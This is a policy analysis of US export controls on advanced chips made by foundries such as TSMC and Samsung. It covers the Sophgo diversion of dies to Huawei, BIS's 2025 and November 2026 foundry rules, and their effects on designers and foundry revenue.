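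TSMC had other clues. Few products need a 7-nanometre die that large, and most of those that do are graphics chips, AI chips, server processors or network switches. In August 2024 the Taiwanese research institute DSET reported that Bitmain was trying to challenge Nvidia in AI chips. Taiwanese prosecutors had raided Bitmain's operations in 2021 over illegal recruitment of chip engineers, and four defendants pleaded guilty. None of this pointed to Huawei, but it gave TSMC reason to ask whether a Chinese customer's very large die was really below the limit.

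### What Washington did next

In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to halt certain shipments to China from the 11th of that month, The Hindu reported in *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024), citing a person familiar with the matter. The order covered chips at 7 nanometres or below for AI accelerators and graphics processors. TSMC's notice to its Chinese customers that month, which first looked like the company's own decision, therefore followed a US government order.

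US officials call this an "is informed" letter. The department uses it to notify an individual company that it now needs a licence for certain sales, and it takes effect without the months of drafting that a regulation requires. The department had sent such letters in 2022 to Nvidia, AMD and three American makers of chipmaking equipment, and later turned them into general rules.

The letter also removed the weak point in the TSMC case, which was that the existing rules let a Chinese order for an AI chip go ahead if the customer said the chip was below the performance threshold. The letter covered all AI and graphics chips, so a false performance figure no longer helped. Designers whose AI chips really were below the threshold lost access as well. According to Macao News, others feared that TSMC would extend the halt to ordinary processors, smartphone chips and chips for self-driving cars.

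In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List along with 13 other companies in China and two in Singapore. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) said the 16 companies supported China's development of advanced chips, supplied Chinese public security agencies and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". Unlike the House committee, BIS did not say in the notice that Sophgo had already passed anything on. The listing also covers foreign-made products, and BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. BIS published the 2025 foundry rule on the same day.

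TSMC's liability is unresolved. In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke them, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. SemiAnalysis put the value of the wafers at $500 million, which would make the maximum fine $1 billion. Patel and colleagues reported the fine as if it had already been imposed and called it twice TSMC's profit, but the $500 million was the total value of the wafers.

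The House committee still described the penalty as "potential" in its August 2026 letter, nearly two years after TSMC stopped the shipments. A $1 billion fine would be a little over 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion.

### What this means for foundry controls

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. With one die in each 910B and two in each 910C, those chips would have needed roughly 2 million dies before packaging losses. TSMC's supply could have covered all of them, although Huawei also used dies from SMIC.

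SMIC would have struggled to replace that supply. CSIS reported that in early 2025 SMIC was making about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month and getting only about 16 fully working Ascend dies from each. Matching the 2.9 million dies would have taken about 181,000 wafers, or nine months of SMIC's entire 7-nanometre output, which also had to supply Huawei's phones. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about the middle of 2026.

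This case is good evidence that access to a foreign foundry matters, but much weaker evidence that US law had a gap. The Huawei restrictions already covered the order, and the performance threshold covered at least the later shipments. Another ban on the same dies would still have relied on the same customer to tell the truth.

The case shows why the check should rely on facts a foundry can verify itself. BIS drew this conclusion in its 2025 rule, which starts from the process node and the number of transistors. A foundry always knows the node, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm. The case also shows why foundries should scrutinize even long-standing customers.

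The Sophgo case does not explain why the rule begins at 16/14 nanometres, because Sophgo's dies were 7-nanometre and a presumption starting at 7 nanometres would have caught them. BIS may have good reasons for including older processes, since a large enough chip can reach the performance threshold on them, but this case is not evidence for including them.

It is also unclear how often this happens. A private laboratory discovered the diversion after TSMC had delivered most or all of the dies. TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the House committee. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and a 5-nanometre server processor from TSMC. In March that year, CSIS had written that the foundry rule would probably shut Chinese AI chip designers out of TSMC even if they used shell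 companies. But it warned that a designer on the approved list could be tempted to order for Huawei, in which case the foundry would again be relying on a trusted customer's word.

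## How do the US foundry rules work, and what did the November 2026 rule change?

Before a foundry ships a chip, it has to work out whether the chip falls under 3A090.a, the control-list paragraph for the most powerful AI chips, and if so whether the shipment needs a licence. For classification, BIS's 2025 foundry rule requires foundries to assume that an advanced chip is an AI chip unless someone trustworthy vouches for it. The licence requirement for most shipments outside China came from a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing four months later. For the next eighteen months, a foundry could classify a chip as an AI chip and still have no clear duty to seek a licence for those shipments. The November 2026 rule filled that gap and also made it harder for designers from many countries to show that their ordinary chips fall outside 3A090.a.

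### What a foundry must presume

Public comments on BIS's earlier rules commonly requested more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip stays under the performance thresholds (BIS, 2025). The resulting rule covers any logic chip that a foundry makes at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon as a fin, and the gate that switches it wraps around several sides. The industry adopted this structure at about the 16/14-nanometre node, so the two tests mostly catch the same chips. The transistor test matters because node names are only labels, and a foundry could choose a different one.

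When a foundry or packaging firm wants to ship such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. Without the second presumption, a customer could avoid the control by calling its product a gaming chip. As ArentFox Schiff explained, chips that are not for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800 fall outside 3A090.a. More powerful ones, such as high-end gaming processors, may qualify for licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual licence.

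By default, the rules therefore treat a phone processor from a 5-nanometre line the same way as an Nvidia H100. The foundry has to rebut the presumption before it can treat the processor as an ordinary product.

Rebutting the presumption lets the foundry classify the chip by its actual performance, as it normally would, and give weight to the designer's figures. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 is still controlled under 3A090.a, whoever vouches for it. The presumption applies only to chips, not to the boards and servers that contain them, so it mostly comes up when a foundry sends dies to a designer or a packaging firm.

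### Designers whose word counts

A foundry can rebut the presumption if the designer is approved or authorised.

BIS keeps a list of approved designers. The first version, published with the 2025 rule, had 33 names. Most were American, including companies well outside the AI industry such as Boeing, Honeywell and Texas Instruments. The foreign companies included Infineon, NXP, Nokia, Sony, MediaTek and Realtek, but none were from South Korea or Israel. A committee of US agencies decides on additions after considering an applicant's ownership, record on export controls, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country cannot apply, because BIS thought they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. A failed application does not trigger any new licence requirement.

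Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not vetted but considers low-risk because of where they come from. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in US country group A:1 or A:5. These groups are mainly members of international export control agreements, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in a restricted country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

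BIS meant this status to be temporary. Under the original rule, from 13 April 2026 a designer would be authorised only if it had applied to become approved, and then only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to result in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

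The rule allows designers to apply after 31 December and get their 180 days. The April notice describes that date as the deadline for applications, but the amendment only changed the date in the rule. A company founded in 2027 could apparently still apply, although a cautious foundry might want BIS to confirm that.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on each authorised designer for which they make 3A090.a chips, including chips they only presume to be in that category. The report names the designer and a contact person, lists the products with their model numbers if known, and gives the quantity sold. It is due about a month after the quarter ends. Foundries don't have to file this report for approved designers.

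The foundry attaches a questionnaire about the customer, covering whether the company is legitimate, whether it or any other party to the deal appears on a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag, which the foundry has to investigate before going ahead.

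BIS gave foundries this job because only a few of them can make such chips, and they deal with many more designers and packaging firms. It expected the burden to be small, forecasting only 375 additional licence applications a year. Customers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most customers would qualify.

The weakness of authorised status is that it starts with the designer's own answers, and the government vets the designer only later. Foundries also relied on their customers' statements in the Sophgo case. But BIS now gets the customer's name and order quantities every three months, and a company that openly belongs to a Chinese group cannot qualify.

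### Packaging and the transistor count

Under the 2025 rule, a designer that is neither approved nor authorised can still get an ordinary chip cleared if the foundry packages the die itself outside the restricted countries, or if a packaging firm on another BIS list does so. The first version of that list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

The foundry or packaging firm must state that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion for shipments in 2029 or later. The text has no figure for 2028, although BIS presumably intended the 35 billion limit to last until 2029.

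The foundry does not have to count real transistors. It can estimate them with a formula:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

Density here is the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. Real chips are less dense, so the formula usually overestimates the transistor count. If the result is below the limit, the foundry is safe. If it is above, the foundry may run standard design software on the customer's layout file and use the lower figure. For a package with several dies, the counts are added together.

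The next table shows how large a single die can be before the formula puts its transistor count over 30 billion, based on commonly published density estimates for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Die area at 30 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometres | about 29 million | about 1,030 mm² |
| 7 nanometres | about 91 million | about 330 mm² |
| 5 nanometres | about 138 million | about 220 mm² |

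A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so a single 16-nanometre die can never reach the limit. This weakens the complaint that the 16/14-nanometre threshold is too low, at least for the 2025 rule. A company that designs 16-nanometre chips for cars or televisions could always clear them by having the foundry or a firm on the list package them. Only designs with several large dies would have a problem.

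The limit of 30 billion transistors would have caught the dies that Sophgo ordered for Huawei. The formula multiplies the die area of 666 square millimetres by 91 million transistors per square millimetre, which gives about 61 billion. The more realistic estimate of 44 billion is also far above the limit.

It is less clear that a limit of 30 billion transistors is low enough. BIS considered it very unlikely that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but the House Select Committee on China disagreed. The H100 supports the committee's view, with about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 200 TPP per billion transistors. A chip with the same proportions and 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, well above 4,800. It would legally be in 3A090.a, but once the packaging firm had cleared it, the foundry would again depend on the designer to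 disclose that. In November 2026, BIS kept the limit but stopped designers from certain countries from using the route.

### The missing licence requirement

The presumption only determines how a chip is classified. In 2025, the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published one day before the foundry rule. Under the Diffusion Rule, a 3A090.a chip needed a licence for any destination unless an exception applied. Two exceptions mattered for foundries, one for shipments to close allies and one for shipments for development and manufacturing. For 3A090.a chips, the foundry rule limited both exceptions to chips from approved or authorised designers. A large AI chip from any other designer would therefore have needed an individual licence, even for delivery to a packaging firm in an allied country.

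In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule stayed in force, but without the worldwide licence requirement, finding that a chip was in 3A090.a often had no consequence. Foundries still needed a licence to ship AI chips to China and other countries already covered by the 2023 controls, but no enforceable worldwide requirement applied to shipments to, for example, an unlisted designer in Malaysia.

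National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) likened BIS's handling of the AI Diffusion Rule to throwing out a toaster before buying a new one. That is a little unfair, because older controls remained, but nobody could be certain which ones. Morrison Foerster wrote that it had been unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance were still valid. One of these was the requirement for companies with a parent in a restricted country, which should have stopped a Chinese company from ordering AI chips through a foreign subsidiary.

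The BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the parent-company requirement still applied, but the guidance covered only purchases of finished chips. The letters from Banks and Kim in June and from Moolenaar in August addressed the remaining gap, which was chips that a foundry makes to a customer's own design. Moolenaar's letter covered unapproved designers outside China in general, which would include a company whose Chinese ownership TSMC did not know about.

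The parent-company requirement could not fully solve this problem, because it works only if the foundry knows who the parent is. Addressing Moolenaar's concern would take a requirement that covered every designer BIS had no reason to trust, even if no one had found a Chinese owner.

### What BIS changed in November 2026

The November rule added a provision to section 744.23 of the export regulations. National Law Review explained that a foundry now needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip of 16/14 nanometres or newer to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence for all AI chips everywhere, with exceptions. The new provision depends on the designer, so it doesn't cover most of the trade in Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS could repeal the AI Diffusion Rule without reopening the gap.

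BIS also restricted the use of packaging to rebut the presumption. The two packaging routes are now closed if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of these places:

- country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the same rule added to the destinations that need a licence for AI chips.

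BIS said it included the additional destinations because they pose a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Department can designate more countries later. Designers there would probably lose the packaging routes too, since BIS described the change as applying to designers in places that face a licence requirement.

Foundries also have to check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, which is broader than checking where its parent is headquartered. For example, a Chinese investor with a minority stake and the right to appoint management could control a customer without being its parent.

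BIS also interpreted an existing rule broadly. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to ship AI chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that this wording has always covered companies that buy the chips directly or indirectly, even if someone else receives them. It would therefore cover a Chinese company that pays a Thai designer to order dies and take delivery of them. BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Most of the dispute over this interpretation concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster described BIS's claims about past arrangements of this kind as significant but contestable.

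The rule took effect on publication, with a grace period of up to 30 days for some shipments already in transit. Because it is an interim final rule, BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it afterwards. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the wording as evidence that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. BIS's commitment to the rule matters because it will process the applications from designers.

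### Who can still rebut the presumption

Summaries of the November rule give different impressions of who it affects. The Vanguard USA wrote that designers in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 can no longer rebut the presumption unless they are approved or authorised, but did not mention the five additional countries when describing this change. National Law Review included them. Holland & Knight emphasised a worldwide licence requirement that affects every designer outside Taiwan and groups A:1 and A:5 that BIS has not already approved.

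These accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different steps. The country list determines who can use packaging to show that a chip is not in 3A090.a. The worldwide requirement applies only to chips that are in 3A090.a, either because of their actual performance or because nobody has rebutted the presumption. A designer in Chile cannot be authorised, but a packaging firm on the BIS list can still show that the designer's 10-billion-transistor chip is not in 3A090.a, and the foundry then needs no licence under the new provision. If the same designer orders a large AI chip, the foundry does need a licence.

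| Location of the designer and its ultimate parent | Can it be authorised? | Can packaging clear its chips? | Can it apply to be approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, most of Europe | Yes, temporarily | Yes | Yes |
| Countries outside all the groups, such as Chile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, and D:1 or D:4 countries such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes |
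| China, Macau and the other restricted countries | No | No | No |

If a designer and its parent are in different places, the foundry has to check both locations. For example, a design company in Singapore with a Japanese parent cannot use the packaging routes, because the company itself is in Singapore.

Israel is difficult to place in the table. It is in group D:4, so a literal reading of the law firms' country list would close the packaging routes to Israeli designers. But BIS described the affected designers as those in destinations "which face a license requirement" for AI chips. The 2023 licence requirement exempted D:4 countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer US partners, and Israel is in A:6. If that exemption still applies, Israeli designers can continue to clear small chips through packaging. The stricter reading would affect Israeli companies that design ordinary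 networking, car or camera chips at 16 nanometres or below. Which reading applies matters more to them than the better-known question of whether they can be authorised.

### Four orders

These orders are invented, but each is a type the rules were meant to sort. All four designers order from TSMC, and none is on the approved list or the Entity List.

| Order | 2025 rule as written | From May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
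|---|---|---|---|
| US start-up, AI chip with 50 billion transistors | No individual licence | No licence | No licence while the start-up is authorised |
| Israeli designer, AI chip with 60 billion transistors | Licence | No licence requirement that BIS was enforcing | Licence |
| Chinese designer, phone processor with 19 billion transistors | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Malaysian firm with a Chinese parent, AI die with 45 billion transistors | Licence | Unclear | Licence |

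A California start-up wants TSMC to make its die and ASE to package it with HBM in Taiwan. US rules cover transfers within a foreign country, so they cover TSMC's delivery to ASE. The chip has too many transistors for the packaging routes, but the start-up qualifies as an authorised designer. It fills in the questionnaire, and TSMC reports the order to BIS. The chip's actual TPP is 8,000, so it falls under 3A090.a anyway. Under the 2025 rule, the manufacturing exception would have covered the delivery to ASE. Since November 2026 the delivery needs no licence, because the destination is Taiwan and the designer is authorised.

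If the start-up applies for approved status on 31 December 2026, its authorised status runs out 180 days later, on 29 June 2027. If BIS has not decided by then, TSMC will need a licence even to send the dies to ASE. A chip takes several months to manufacture, so the start-up may have to place an order without knowing whether TSMC will be able to deliver it. Nvidia does not face this risk because it is on the approved list. Applying earlier reduces the start-up's risk only if BIS also decides earlier, because the 180 days start with the application.

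The Israeli designer also has a large AI chip with HBM, which TSMC will package in Taiwan and ship to Israel. The company can't be authorised, because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, and the chip's transistor count rules out the packaging routes. The 2025 rule as written required a licence for this order, but BIS never enforced the worldwide requirement and the older controls on destinations exempted Israel, so in practice the order could go ahead until November 2026. TSMC now needs a licence, and would still need one if it shipped the chip to a customer in Germany instead.

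The Israeli company can apply for approval, but applying does not give it the 180 days that a designer from Taiwan or France would get, so it has to wait for a decision or a licence. The November rule seems harder on this company than its purpose requires, since nobody in the exchange of letters had complained about Israeli designers. BIS could fix this by putting well-known Israeli companies on the list, or by adding Israel to the countries whose designers can be authorised.

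Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC made in 2025, has 19 billion transistors by Xiaomi's count and no HBM. A Chinese company ordering a similar chip has never been able to qualify as an approved or authorised designer. Under the 2025 rule, it could still have TSMC or ASE package the chip in Taiwan and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Because the chip was also not for data centres and had a low TPP, TSMC could then ship it to China without a licence.

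Since November 2026 the packaging firm's statement no longer counts, because the designer is Chinese. TSMC must treat the phone processor as a data-centre AI chip and get a licence to ship it, even if everyone involved knows it isn't one. The designer could redesign the chip for a planar 28-nanometre process, which the presumption doesn't cover, but the result would not be a competitive phone processor.

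This is the biggest change for ordinary Chinese chip designers, and it makes the objection that the threshold is too broad much stronger than it was against the 2025 rule. A 16-nanometre television chip cannot reach 30 billion transistors on one die, yet it now needs a licence if the designer is Chinese. BIS had a reason to stop trusting the packaging routes, since a die just under the limit can exceed the performance threshold. But it could have kept a transistor limit for Chinese designers and lowered it to, say, 10 billion without HBM, which would mean a TPP of about 2,000 at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors. That would have allowed most television and car chips and still stopped the large phone processors.

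Suppose a firm that designs chips in Penang, and whose parent is in Shanghai, had ordered a 7-nanometre AI die from TSMC for delivery to Malaysia. The 2025 rule as written would have required a licence, because the firm could not be authorised and the die was too large for the packaging routes. After May 2025, TSMC would have had to decide whether the parent-company requirement was still in force. After the guidance of 31 May 2026, it would also have had to decide whether that requirement extended to a custom die. A cautious foundry would have refused the order, although there was an argument for accepting it.

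Since November 2026, TSMC has needed a licence for three separate reasons. Malaysia is a destination that requires one, the designer is neither approved nor authorised, and the designer's parent is Chinese. The designer also cannot become approved. The overlap matters most if the designer hides its parent. Even if TSMC believed the designer was Malaysian-owned, it would still need a licence, and BIS could examine the application before any dies left Taiwan.

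The same parent would have a better chance with a front company in Taiwan, Japan or the United States. If the company concealed its ownership, it could claim authorised status by answering TSMC's questionnaire. From 2027 it would have to apply to BIS for approval and include information about its ownership. But it would be authorised for up to 180 days while BIS considered the application, which may be long enough for TSMC to complete a production run. BIS could prevent this by making new designers wait until it has checked their ownership, but that would put the honest American start-up in the same position as the Israeli designer.

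## What have the tighter foundry rules done so far, and should they go further?

TSMC and Samsung began holding back chips for Chinese customers within days of the November 2026 rule, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times, Reuters and Nikkei Asia. Neither company has confirmed the reports. According to The Straits Times, TSMC told Reuters on 20 November that it was "aware of and will comply with" the new regulations and that it does not comment on market rumours. Samsung declined to comment.

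### The first weeks

The Financial Times first reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would suspend some processor shipments while they applied for US licences, according to the summary in World Journal's *傳美出口管制新規衝擊 台積電、三星暫停部分對中晶片出貨*. Two of the Financial Times's sources said consumer electronics companies had received the same notice.

A day later, Reuters cited two people familiar with TSMC's guidance. They said TSMC was halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customer had a US licence, and was otherwise offering Chinese designers only its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Reuters reported that customers would obtain the licences, whereas the Financial Times reported that the foundries would apply for them.

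In Nikkei's report, the broadest, TSMC had also paused shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Vanguard USA pointed out that this account didn't give the number of shipments or the length of the delay.

The pause is very likely real. Three newsrooms reported it within a few days, and shipping without a required licence would be a large risk for any foundry. The risk is especially large for TSMC, which may still face a US penalty over the Sophgo dies. The extent of the pause is much less clear. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, noted that nobody had confirmed the scale of Samsung's suspension.

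The licence applications were still pending on 28 November, when Kiến Thức's *TSMC siết đơn chip Trung Quốc, Xiaomi và OPPO bị ảnh hưởng?* described approval of phone chips as fairly likely but slow. Deliveries in the first month will understate the rule's effect because of the grace period for shipments in transit.

### Who is waiting for chips

Chinese designers of AI chips have the most to lose from tighter rules. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some of them still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements. That is surprising, because the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC two years earlier to stop such shipments. These designers probably used the packaging route in the 2025 rule, which was still open to them.

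Samsung's Chinese customers include Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Both had been looking for alternatives to scarce Nvidia processors. Asianet Newsable pointed out that the Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had suspended shipments to either company, though some later reports implied that it had.

Social media posts claimed that TSMC had cut off the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo altogether. CafeF's *Không có "danh sách đen" nào* explained why this is probably wrong. The rule depends on where a chip's designer has its headquarters, and many of these companies' phones use main processors from Qualcomm in the United States or MediaTek in Taiwan, which TSMC can keep making. The rule could still affect Xiaomi's own XRING processors and any other chips the phone makers design themselves. Oppo has less at stake than Xiaomi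 because it closed its chip design unit in 2023.

Car chips vary more. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer of chips for driver assistance, advertises 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its Journey 5, a 16-nanometre chip, and 560 trillion for the newer Journey 6P. Multiplying by the bit length gives the TPP:

Journey 5: 128 × 8 = 1,024

Journey 6P: 560 × 8 = 4,480

The older chip is far below the 4,800 threshold for AI chips, but the newer one is only 7% below it, so a small error or lie in the designer's figures could mean it actually exceeds the threshold. A rule that exempted all "car chips" would exempt both.

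The delays that start-ups outside China face depend on where they are based. A young company in Taiwan or Japan can qualify as an authorised designer, so it mostly has to complete the paperwork and wait for TSMC to check it. Companies in Singapore or Malaysia can't qualify, and Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for those designing advanced chips unless BIS had already approved them. Nikkei's source said the rule would hit "many emerging startups in many Asian nations". Start-ups often depend on a single product, and a delay that makes Xiaomi miss a launch date could use up a start-up's money.

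### Is 16 nanometres the right line?

The industry's main complaint is that the rule covers technology that is about ten years old and common in televisions, phones and cars. The 16/14-nanometre presumption dates from the 2025 rule, although Tom's Hardware presented it as new. In November, BIS changed the evidence that can overcome it.

Supporters of the line reply that a foundry always knows its own process, whereas a performance test is only as reliable as the person who supplies the figures, as Sophgo's order showed.

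They can also point to chips made with old technology that reach the AI threshold. The American start-up Groq built its first AI chip on a 14-nanometre process, with about 27 billion transistors on a die of 725 square millimetres. By Groq's figures, it performs up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 6,000, and it has no HBM. A Chinese designer could have ordered a similar chip, and a packaging firm could have truthfully confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This is strong evidence for closing the route as it stood, and against the claim that nothing made at 14 nanometres matters for AI.

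The chip would not necessarily be very useful. Groq's die holds only 230 megabytes of memory, so running a large language model takes hundreds of dies. A designer who wants a 14-nanometre chip can also go to SMIC, which has made them for years. Refusing such orders at foreign foundries therefore has a real but small benefit.

The argument about honesty explains why BIS starts from the process node, but not why it should ignore other things a foundry can measure for itself. BIS's formula already estimates the transistor count from the die area, without relying on the customer. The problem with the old exemption was that its limit of 30 billion transistors was too high.

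A safe number is possible to estimate. Groq's chip delivers about 224 TPP per billion transistors, slightly more than the H100's ratio of nearly 200. A small, dense chip can fall under 3A090.a from 1,600 TPP, so the limit has to keep even an efficient AI chip below that:

1,600 ÷ 224 ≈ 7 billion transistors

Based on the published density estimates that BIS's formula would require, this limit would allow dies of up to about 240 square millimetres at 16 nanometres, 77 at 7 nanometres and 51 at 5 nanometres. The 16-nanometre maximum leaves room for most television chips and simple car chips. BIS would have to require packaging outside China by a firm it trusts, since otherwise a designer could order many small dies and join them later. The limit is a starting point, because a more efficient design than Groq's would need a lower one.

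This limit would not help phone processors. Xiaomi's XRING O1 has 19 billion transistors, far more than the limit allows, but its AI unit reaches only 44 trillion operations per second by the company's count. At 8 bits that is about 350 TPP, or 7% of the threshold, and the graphics unit adds far too little to close the gap. Phone chips are large because they combine many functions, so their transistor count is a poor guide to their AI performance. They need a different solution from television chips.

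### What the foundries could lose

TSMC publishes its revenue by region and by process, but not the two together, so the cost to it has to be estimated. Applying mainland China's 11% share in the third quarter of 2024 to that year's revenue of about $90 billion gives roughly $9.9 billion from Chinese customers. Across all customers, about 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2024 came from processes at 7 nanometres or newer, 8% from the 16/20-nanometre group and 7% from 28 nanometres. If Chinese customers bought the same mix, the annual amounts would be:

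| Process | Estimated TSMC revenue from Chinese customers, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 7 nanometres or newer | $6.8 billion |
| 16/20 nanometres | $0.8 billion |
| 28 nanometres | $0.7 billion |
| Older processes | $1.6 billion |

The first two rows total $7.6 billion, the estimated revenue that the November rule puts at risk. This is probably too high, because Chinese customers are likely to use more of the older processes than Apple or Nvidia do, and Washington had already stopped much of the AI chip business by the end of 2024. The estimate excludes revenue from authorised foreign designers.

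A delay would cost TSMC less than a refusal. If BIS took three months to license every order and then approved them all, TSMC would receive up to $1.9 billion later than planned. It could also sell some of the capacity to other customers, at least on its newest processes, where demand from American AI companies is strong. Analysts cited in World Journal's *美祭新出口管制 台積特定晶片暫停銷陸 三星同步喊卡* expected short-term disruption and higher compliance costs, with demand moving elsewhere in the long run. That forecast is reasonable for TSMC at 3 nanometres. At 16 nanometres, where TSMC has fewer customers waiting, a lost order is more likely to leave machines idle.

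Samsung may be worse off than TSMC relative to its size, because its foundry is much smaller and has fewer large customers to replace Chinese ones. Samsung does not publish its foundry revenue separately, so there is no comparable estimate. Segye Ilbo's *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* described the effect on both companies as delayed shipments, with lost sales if Washington refuses the licences.

### Automatic denial for AI chips

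Washington could go further by refusing every licence for an AI chip designed by a Chinese company. The House Select Committee on China comes closest to proposing this. It wants Washington to restrict licensed AI chip sales to China, but its complaints about foundries concerned gaps in coverage.

In practice the change would be small. Applications to send powerful AI chips to China normally face a presumption of denial, and the exception that BIS created in January 2026 fits Nvidia's chips much better than a Chinese designer's. It caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company's custom chip normally has no American sales, so its cap would be zero. Under the interpretation in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the easier treatment is also tied to chips that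 first enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff, so a die going directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen would not qualify.

Automatic denial would therefore cost foundries almost nothing beyond what they have already lost. Its main effect would be to stop a future administration from quietly making exceptions. Whether that justifies a new rule depends on what else Washington allows. The US approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If all of these were H200s, their combined computing power would equal that of almost 3 million chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold. Compared with sales on that scale, refusing a few more foundry orders would make little difference.

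### Faster licences for phone chips

The foundries and phone makers have an interest in quick approval, and an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably grant licences for phone chips eventually. The House committee has asked for faster vetting of designers, but vetting is separate from licensing, and Chinese designers cannot gain approved status.

The risk in approving these orders quickly is that a designer might disguise an AI chip as a phone processor, but the die area limits how much harm that could do. The XRING O1 measures about 109 square millimetres. A die that size filled with AI circuits as dense in computing power as the H100's would reach about 2,100 TPP, a little less than the H20 that Nvidia designed for China, and it would have no HBM if the foundry or a trusted firm did the packaging. A newer process would raise the TPP somewhat. The risk is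 worth checking for, but it hardly justifies delaying every phone processor for months.

BIS already has a model for such a check. Since 2023 it has let exporters send some gaming chips to China if they notify it first and it doesn't object within 25 days. For phone chips, BIS could ask the foundry for the die area, the packaging firm and the number of chips, and refuse anything with HBM. BIS says the November change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. A notice before each new product would provide that oversight, and would let TSMC recover whatever part of the $6.8 billion comes from Chinese phone chips.

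Without a separate procedure, BIS has two bad options. It can review phone chips under the policy for AI chips, which starts from a presumption of denial, or it can approve them one by one based on their actual performance, which takes up a small staff's time on chips that nobody considers dangerous.

### Moving the line

Nikkei's source complained that the rule was too broad but did not propose a better threshold. The most natural candidate is 7 nanometres, the node of the Sophgo dies. Moving the threshold there would free chips for televisions and many cars, and return up to $0.8 billion a year to TSMC by the estimate above. It would not help Xiaomi, whose processors are much newer, and it would reopen foreign foundries to chips like Groq's. A 7-billion-transistor limit is the better choice because it would free most of the same harmless products with less risk.

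Moving the line to 28 nanometres would put at risk TSMC's remaining advanced business with China, worth at least $0.7 billion a year, to block chips that are poorly suited to AI. Chinese foundries make 28-nanometre chips in large numbers, so most of the orders would go to them.

### Packaging and design services

AI Frontiers' proposal to put Huawei's packaging partners on the Entity List would cost foundries little directly, because those partners mostly compete with them in packaging or buy from other suppliers. It would also do little to stop a new front company that nobody has connected to Huawei. TSMC's new checks on packaging providers address that problem more directly, if the reports are correct.

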